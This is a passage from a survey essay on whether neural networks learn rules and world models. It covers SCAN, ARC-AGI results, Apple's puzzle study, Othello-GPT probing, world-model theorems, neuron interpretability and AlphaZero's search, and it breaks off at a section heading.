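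Copying digits is a long way from language. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested more modern networks on SCAN, an artificial language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP. A few rules cover the whole language, such as

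translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

where x can be any suitable command. Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network, which read a command one word at a time, and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways. These are the best results on each test.

| What the test commands required | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing special (a random fifth of all commands) | 99.8% |
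| Longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| New combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| New combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

On the random test, a network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the rest right. In the length test, training commands needed at most 22 actions and test commands needed 24 to 48, though every word in the test commands had appeared in training. Giving the best network the correct answer length raised its accuracy to 60.2%, so stopping too early explained only some of its errors.

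In the "jump" test, the training set included "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The networks learned "walk twice" and "jump" but could not translate "jump twice". They did far better with "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the translations of commands such as "walk left", so the training examples already combined it with other actions. Adding 32 different combinations with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy to 88.4%, but someone who understood "twice" would not need those examples.

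Even networks that scored well made strange errors. One could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". The result was strong evidence that the recurrent networks of 2017 did not learn SCAN's rules as rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that a network could do well on SCAN without generalising in a strong sense, so a high score would not have proved that a network had learned the rules.

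### How later systems passed SCAN

Some researchers changed the architecture. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that processes grammar and word meanings separately and did much better than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks also outperformed those recurrent networks, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the convolutional networks' errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

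In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got a language model to solve SCAN without training it on the task. Their method, least-to-most prompting, shows the model a few examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and translate those in order. For "jump around left twice", the model first translates "jump left", then "jump around left", and then the whole command, using each answer in the next step. With 14 examples of translation, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got 99.7% of the longer commands right. The same model scored about 16% when the prompt showed reasoning steps without this breakdown.

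SCAN had been online for years, so the model's training data may have included some of the benchmark's commands. However, memorization cannot explain the difference in results between the two prompts. The model's size and broad training probably enabled it to follow the procedure, but people supplied the procedure. Later language models learned through reinforcement learning to break problems into steps without being given such examples.

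Lake and Baroni published their own solution in Nature in 2023 as *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used a standard Transformer with only about 1.4 million weights and changed how they trained it, an idea they had suggested in 2017. They trained it on about 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented grammar. Each task included some commands with their translations and new ones to translate. Because the meanings of words changed from task to task, memorising them did not help, and the network had to infer them from each task's examples.

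Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people. Each person saw 14 examples in which made-up words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. On ten new phrases, people gave the answer the rules required about 81% of the time, and the network about 82%. The network also made mistakes similar to people's, partly because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training.

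On SCAN, the network's error rate was below 1% on new combinations with "jump" and 100% on the longer commands. Its training had taught it to use a new word in familiar patterns, but not to extend those patterns.

This is still the best evidence of the three for the claim that a system can learn everything it needs, because nobody gave the network a component for handling variables or a procedure to follow. However, people chose 100,000 grammars that had little in common except the kind of rule they wanted the network to learn. Teaching by carefully chosen examples is easier to scale than writing rules by hand, but it still depends on someone knowing which kind of rule matters.

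### Chollet's case for learning programs

In two essays in July 2017, François Chollet gave a more general reason to expect failures like those on SCAN. In *The limitations of deep learning*, on the Keras blog, he compared a network to a person smoothing out a crumpled ball of paper. Each input is a point in space, and each layer moves the points a little, until inputs that need different answers lie apart. Gradient descent works only if these movements are smooth. The network also needs training examples close to any point for which it must give an answer.

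Many rules are not smooth. Whole numbers alternate between odd and even, for example, but nothing makes a curve fitted to the answers for 1 to 20 keep alternating from 21 to 40. Networks can go wrong outside their training range even when the rule is perfectly smooth. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) reports that networks trained on numbers between −5 and 5 learned to output the number they received, but their errors grew steeply outside that range.

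Chollet called this local generalisation. People can handle radically new situations with little or no new data, which he called extreme generalisation. A network might need millions of practice launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whereas engineers can use physics to work out the route in one or a few attempts.

Chollet concluded that programming, long-term planning and scientific reasoning were out of reach for deep learning, "no matter how much data you throw at them". His example was that nobody could train a network to turn a description of a software product into its code. Language models now do this routinely, so the prediction was wrong. Chollet pictured a network as one smooth mapping, and Darwiche described it as a function. Both descriptions fit a single run of a network better than a modern system that reasons in steps and can test its code.

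The second Keras blog essay, *The future of deep learning*, proposed that models should become more like programs, combining "geometric" modules that recognise patterns with "algorithmic" modules for reasoning and search. Chollet gave AlphaGo as an early example of this combination. Finding such programs automatically is called program synthesis. A program that divides a number by two and checks the remainder can identify every even number, however few examples were used to find it.

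### A puzzle about coloured regions

In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Its first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule and apply it to another grid.

Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, describe a puzzle in which grey lines divide the grid into black regions, each with a single coloured cell at its centre. In the output, a blue cell turns its whole region pink, a red one orange, a green one cyan and a yellow one purple.

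A program-synthesis system tests candidate programs on the example pairs. "Paint every region pink" works only where a region's central cell is blue. "Find each region, look up the colour for its central cell, and paint the region" reproduces every example, so the system runs that program on the test grid. Checking a program is quick and exact, but as in planning, the system needs good guesses about which of the many candidates to try.

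Johan Sokrates Wind won the first ARC contest, in 2020, with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. It solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none and people were estimated to solve 85%. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt combined program search with a newer language model, which wrote and refined thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, this method solved 43% at a cost of $40,000.

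### From o3 to Astra

On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run the contest, announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3. This language model had been trained through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before answering. It solved 75.7% of the hidden puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize first estimated that the longer run cost about $3,000 per puzzle, then raised the estimate to as much as $30,000. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, so the model had seen the format in training, but it still had to work out the rules of the hidden puzzles.

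ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People averaged about 60% on it, and the public version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 3%. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal, and are scored on how many actions they need.

The table gives results on puzzles and games that ARC Prize had not published. Costs are for a whole run.

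| Test | System | Date | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Language model writing programs (Greenblatt) | June 2024 | 43.0% | $40,000 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, long run | December 2024 | 87.5% | $300,000 or more |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Language model building a program library (Pang) | September 2025 | 26.0% | $476 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Language model refining English instructions (Berman) | September 2025 | 29.4% | $3,648 |
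| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner (Chen) | December 2026 | 91.25% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | September 2026 | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its full reasoning | September 2026 | 99.9% | $18,817 |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the May figure, along with 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize paid roughly $13 per game attempted. When Astra kept its full reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%.

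### How the winning systems work

The two Astra results come from the same model in different harnesses. The standard harness passes on only the notes the model saves. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. Set to reason only briefly, the model scored 17.5% in the first harness and 98.0% in the second. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect on an earlier model. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by using a more elaborate agent system.

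The harness that helped Astra gave it a better memory but contained no rules about the games. People added this memory, but it was not the symbol manipulation that Marcus had in mind. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact symbolic notation of its own, with entries such as "P=(24,20)" for the player's position, and used them to plan. Nobody designed this notation, so the result looks like what Marcus called a learned hybrid. Supporters of the learning claim would also count it as a success for their view.

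Program synthesis also did well once language models wrote the programs. Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's contest winner, and three other teams passed 85%. Simon Frieder's entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, running for twelve hours on four graphics processors with no internet access. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) explains that several copies of a language model write and test programs separately, and another process compares and revises their answers. In the games, each copy tries a few actions, records which rules it has confirmed or ruled out, and saves useful code in files. Its weights do not change as it plays. Frieder attributes the results to many design and training choices together, not to any single component.

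Sergey Rodionov's entry on the community leaderboard is closer still to Chollet's proposal. A language model writes a Python program that simulates the game, checks the simulation against what has happened so far, and plans by running it. The entry scored 99% for $400, though on published games that its developer could study beforehand. The approach does not guarantee success. DreamTeam, which also wrote its own simulations, scored 38.1% on the same games and cost $18,000.

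Systems whose designers chose the symbols have done much worse. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver represents objects in a fixed algebra of vectors and searches for rules about them. It reached 94.5% on a simplified test, but only 3.0% on the harder set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It also used a tiny fraction of the computation a large language model uses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the symbols. Still, the results favour hybrids in which a network invents the symbols for each puzzle over those in which people fix them in advance.

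Formal code is not essential either. Jeremy Berman, who had scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 with Python programs, switched to plain English instructions for his ARC-AGI-2 entry. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small Transformer that predicts the output grids directly, without writing a program. It trained from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Its score was about the same as Greenblatt's, though on a public set of puzzles.

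### Apple's puzzles

ARC tests whether a system can find a rule, whereas Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether language models could keep applying one. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, they used four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

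The Apple team compared models that wrote out their reasoning with similar models that did not. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds of model failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they had room to write more. Giving a model the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Marcus saw the results as confirming what he had argued since the 1990s.

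Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listing the language model Claude Opus as a co-author. He objected that the models had to print every move and could run out of space, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could write a short program to solve a tower of fifteen discs. Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, which the Apple team had counted as failures by the models. But the models had already failed on smaller puzzles that had solutions. Lack of space also doesn't explain the failures at ten discs, because a list of 1,023 moves takes perhaps 10,000 tokens and the models could write 64,000.

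Small errors that build up over many steps can also cause a sudden collapse, as in LeCun's formula for long answers. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves only about once in 30,000 attempts. Failure on a long puzzle therefore does not show that a model lacks the rule. A person working without paper would fail too.

Another of Apple's findings is harder to explain this way. One model solved tower puzzles that needed 31 moves but failed on a river crossing that needed 11. The Apple team suggested that longer river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training. This is what one would expect if success depends partly on having seen similar examples.

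In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a model to solve a tower of twenty discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave the model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and had several copies vote on each move. An ordinary program kept track of the discs. The result shows that adding structure around an unreliable network can produce a system that follows rules very reliably, which favours the addition claim. It leaves open whether better training could make the structure unnecessary.

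### What counts as a new case

Marcus chose every example his networks were trained on, as did Lake and Baroni, so they knew exactly what lay outside the training data. Nobody knows this exactly for a language model trained on most public text. Keeping the ARC test puzzles secret prevents a system from memorising their answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. Vakde notes that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can combine familiar concepts into an unfamiliar rule, which is a demanding form of systematic generalisation. It is not evidence that the system can invent new concepts.

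In his 2018 reply to Marcus, Dietterich questioned the distinction, arguing that no method truly goes beyond its data. He said a system appears to leap from X to Y because it represents them in a way that makes them look the same. Lake and Baroni's measurements fit this idea. In the network that failed the "jump" test, the vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The vector for "jump" had a similarity of no more than 0.15 to any other. By the same reasoning, "dax twice" is hardly a new case for a language model that was trained on thousands of verbs and can represent a new one in a similar way.

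Mitchell and colleagues gave a counterexample from astronomy. In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's law of gravity to predict that a comet would return after about 75 years, on an orbit twice as long as any Newton had known. Older models, which fitted each planet separately, could not have made this prediction, however closely they matched the data. On this view, a system has to find a law that holds everywhere rather than rely on a large collection of nearby examples.

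Current systems sometimes find rules that hold beyond their training examples. Astra worked out the rules of games it had not played, and AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. The failures on odd numbers and SCAN were therefore limits of particular networks and training methods, not of learning in general. A narrower form of Marcus's argument still holds, because people can verify a program for copying numbers by reading it, whereas a network's test score covers only the cases someone has tried.

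The cleanest test of how far a language model can generalize beyond its training data would be to repeat Marcus's experiment on a large scale. Researchers would remove one class of uses of a rule from the training text, train a large model on the rest, and test it on the removed uses. Each rule would require a full training run, and the model might still learn the missing cases from related rules that the researchers had not thought to remove.

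## Do trained networks form models of the world by themselves?

The 2018 case for explicit models rested on a contrast between learners that map inputs to outputs and solvers that consult a model somebody has written. That contrast is much weaker if a network trained only to predict its data forms a usable model of whatever produced them. Researchers cannot tell from test scores whether this happens, because a network might reach the right answers without such a model. They have therefore trained networks on small worlds whose rules they know completely, and compared what the networks learned with those worlds.

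### Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. Each square was a token with an arbitrary starting vector, so the model was not given the information that C4 and C5 are neighbours, or even that there is a board.

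On new games, the network's first choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation does not explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues left all games with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data.

Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, and a disc may have changed colour several times. Li and colleagues looked for this information in Othello-GPT's internal numbers with a probe, a second, small network trained to classify each square as black, white or empty from those numbers. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 25% or more when the same kind of probe was applied to an untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

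A simpler, linear probe, which only multiplies the internal numbers by weights and adds them up, was wrong at least 20% of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues found the reason in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas researchers had looked for black and white. A linear probe can read the network's representation, but a weighted sum cannot convert it into black and white, because the conversion also depends on whose turn it is.

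### Changing the board inside the network

A successful probe shows that the internal numbers are related to the board, but the network might not use that information to choose moves. The probe might also have computed the board from a record of the moves. In Pearl's terms, probing shows only an association, and finding out what the network uses requires an intervention.

Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black may play on the empty square, because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, Black would trap nothing in that row, and the move would usually be illegal. Li and colleagues ran Othello-GPT on a sequence of moves, paused it partway through, and used gradient descent to change its internal activations, but not its weights, until the probe classified one chosen disc as the other colour. They repeated the edit in each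 later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the original board from unedited information.

They did this on 1,000 boards and compared the moves the network then favoured with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors per board was 2.68 with the network's original predictions and 0.12 after the edits. On another 1,000 altered boards, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The edits led the network to the right moves for a different board, whereas mere damage would have made its moves worse. This is strong evidence that it chooses moves by using a representation of the board.

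Interpretability methods can easily mislead. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They warn that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Li and colleagues guarded against this by also probing an untrained network for comparison.

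The Othello result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. But the result varies with the training games. When Li and colleagues trained a network on about 140,000 championship games instead of random ones, 5.17% of its first-choice moves were illegal, and the best probe misread 9.4% of squares.

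### Good directions from a bad map

Choosing legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

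Vafa and colleagues proposed testing for consistency instead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the driver has the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The start and end points came from real taxi rides, but a program generated the routes. One network learned from the shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after small changes to street lengths, and a third from random routes.

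| | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Two routes to the same place allow the same continuations | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Whole route is valid | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Whole route is valid, with detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Whole route is valid, with detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |

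By the two tests in the first rows, which the Othello researchers had also used, all three networks appear to have learned the city's layout. The first network also found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues forced it to take an occasional wrong turn, it often failed to reach the destination. With detours at 1% of turns, about a third of routes failed. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly a third of routes would have included at least one detour. This suggests that the network seldom recovered from even a single detour.

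Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the routes that each network produced. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors did not explain the network's map.

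Variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than scale. The second network had about 17 times as many weights as the first and was trained on ten times as many routes, but it handled detours no better. The third was the same size as the second but was trained on three times as many routes, and it handled detours well. A network trained only on efficient routes has no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Othello showed the same pattern. The network trained on random games passed the consistency tests, while the one trained on championship games failed them and broke down as soon as Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves.

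The design of the network mattered too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi experiment with transformers about the same size as the smaller original model, but with 48 layers instead of 12, and reports substantially better results. It also changed the tests so that they did not require longer planning than the training had. Some of the original failure therefore came from the choice of network and tests rather than from learning by prediction itself.

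The large language models of 2024 were similarly inconsistent. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about which of three people sat in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues after both sets in only 21% of cases.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Isaac Newton found a law that also explained the orbits and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would likewise get from predicting orbits to such a law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on only the positions of the planets and the sun over time in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect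 fit.

They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, using a small number of correct examples. If the network had organised its knowledge around Newton's laws, this should have been easy, because the force follows from the masses and the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues took five samples of solar systems and, for each, ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. It found a different formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and speeds.

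The test was harder than it looks because a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. A planet's path therefore reveals very little about its mass, which the force depends on. This does not explain why some of the formulas left out distance, since the network received the positions directly. The network probably learned some other way to predict orbits that did not require Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues point out that other researchers had recovered the law of gravity from a graph network after building Newton's laws of motion into it, a result that favours the addition claim.

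Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They trained networks on the game, then briefly on new tasks that depended only on the board, and checked whether the networks gave the same answers for two sequences of moves that led to the same board. A transformer scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than one that had never learned the game. They also trained a network of another design to report the whole board. It often got discs wrong, but its wrong boards usually allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones.

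This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues. Their edits showed that a network uses its representation of the board to choose legal moves, the task it was trained on. The later experiments show that a network may not use such a representation when it learns another task. Pearl and Darwiche valued models largely because one model can answer many different questions, and by that standard these networks had only part of a model.

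### Two theorems about capable agents

Networks like these can predict well without a full model because their task does not require one. Two theorems from Google DeepMind concern agents that must do more. The first, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), shows that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions after a wide range of changes to that environment.

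Suppose an agent bets on whether the grass will be wet. We announce that we will turn on the sprinkler with probability q, and otherwise cover the grass so that it stays dry. If the sprinkler wets the grass with probability p, the grass will be wet with probability q × p, and a good agent should bet on "wet" once this exceeds one half. We raise q and find that the agent switches its bet at 0.625. Then

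0.625 × p = 0.5, so p = 0.8

We can learn what happens when somebody turns on a sprinkler just from the bets an agent makes. Richens and Everitt proved that with enough questions of this kind, we can work out the whole network of causes behind whatever the agent cares about, including variables it can't observe.

The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the outcome, just as a bet about the grass does not affect the grass, and that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. The agent must also know what has changed, and cope with changes to every relevant variable. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing.

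The second theorem covers agents that do affect their surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent able to reach many goals that take several steps must contain a predictive model of what its actions do. The researchers presented this as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal one.

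A stiff button opens a door 70% of the time. We tell a robot to press it 100 times and let it choose between two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The robot's first move signals its choice. A capable robot chooses the second goal when k is small and switches to the first when k is near 70, so we can work out how reliable the button is from the value of k at which it switches. By repeating this test for every action in every situation, we can reconstruct the robot's model.

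Richens and colleagues assume a finite world that does not change its rules, in which the agent sees everything and can get from any situation to any other. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the reconstructed value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. If δ rises to 0.5, the error for goals of 501 steps is still at most about 0.04.

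An agent that is only approximately general therefore needs only an approximate model, and it may not need to know about rare events at all. If a result has a probability of 0.001, the limit on the model's error for goals of 51 steps is about 0.007, several times the probability. Richens and colleagues also proved that we can learn nothing about an agent's world from its choices if it cares only about the immediate result of its next action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they can only partly observe. It also showed that an agent needs to succeed at far fewer kinds of goal than the original theorem required.

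The taxi networks fit this theory well. A network that fails after one wrong turn is not robust, so neither theorem implies that it has a good map. The theorems also leave open whether training will produce a robust agent. Saying that an agent "contains" a model here means only that the model can be reconstructed from the agent's choices. The agent need not store it in one place or plan with it.

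### How far this answers Pearl

Both theorems support Pearl's view that general intelligence needs a model of causes, but neither implies that people must supply that model. They count against the idea that a purely model-free system could become general. Pearl's argument about data still stands because, as Richens and Everitt stress, an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine.

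Language models' answers to causal questions are hard to interpret because the models train on so much text about causes and effects. A model that answers a question about kidney stones correctly, for example, may be repeating a textbook. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that language models had reached the best accuracy yet on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disputed whether the models were really reasoning about causes.

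Unfamiliar games avoid much of this problem. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to find out what each action does, which is a question about interventions. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score is good evidence that a trained network with a suitable harness can learn the effects of its actions and use that knowledge to plan. The evidence is much weaker for the physical world, as the low scores on the What-If World test suggest.

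There is even less evidence about counterfactuals. Neither theorem covers them, because the models it guarantees predict the effects of actions, not what would have happened in a particular past case. The edits to Othello-GPT come close to a counterfactual, since they show which moves the network would choose if one disc had been the other colour. But the rules of Othello involve no chance, so the edits do not test the harder kind of question that the kidney patient asked.

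### Whether single neurons have single meanings

Li and colleagues knew what to look for inside Othello-GPT because they knew the rules of the game. Nobody has a comparable guide to what a language model might represent, and Marcus complained in 2018 that it was hard to find out why a network gave a particular answer. Some researchers initially hoped that each unit, or neuron, would stand for one concept. But some neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, such as one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. To separate these concepts, researchers trained a second network called a sparse autoencoder and studied its features instead of the original neurons.

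Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped find the early evidence for superposition, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread that evidence. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

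Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Other results give the hypothesis some support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that a model's computations can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled at Anthropic, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Individual facts were spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons stood for something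 related to the fact.

In the same month, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activity in one language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

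Large models may not be easier to understand just because they need only a few active neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold, so a person tracing one answer in the largest model would have far more neurons to examine.

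According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing how billions of weights combine to produce an answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

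If these findings hold up, they weaken the complaint that a network's parts have no names. They do not yet provide the evidence of variables, bindings and operations that Marcus asked for in his debate with Bengio. A neuron that adds "John" looks like a symbol for a name. But to apply the grandparent rule, a network must also keep track of whether John is the parent or the child, and a list of what single neurons mean does not show how it does that.

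## Does strong reasoning need hand-built search and logic? Games, planning and proof

Looking inside networks has not yet shown whether they handle variables in the way Marcus had in mind. Researchers can also test what hand-built search and logic contribute by removing them from a strong system and measuring how much worse it gets. DeepMind did this several times with board-game programs, although at first it overstated how much it had removed.

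### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search, which tries out moves, replies and further moves before choosing one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the network as a function of the position s:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p gives a probability for each possible move, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search then plays out many continuations. In simplified form, at each position it follows the move with the highest score on

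Q + P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of times it has tried all the moves together. Suppose the search has made 16 tries, with these invented numbers:

| Move | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 11 | 0.70 |
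| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The search tries A again. If A's average stays at 0.50, its score drops to 0.69 while B's rises to 0.70, so the search tries B next. It spends most of its effort on the moves that look best, but it keeps checking the others.

AlphaZero trains on games against itself. After each game, gradient descent moves the network's predicted result, v, towards the actual result, and its move probabilities, p, towards the share of tries that the search gave each move. If the network gave a move a probability of 20% and the search gave it 70% of its tries, training raises that probability, and the next search starts from a better guess.

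In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues wrote that it had started "tabula rasa", knowing only the rules of the game. A year later, in *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) said the program had "taught itself from scratch".

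### Removing the rules

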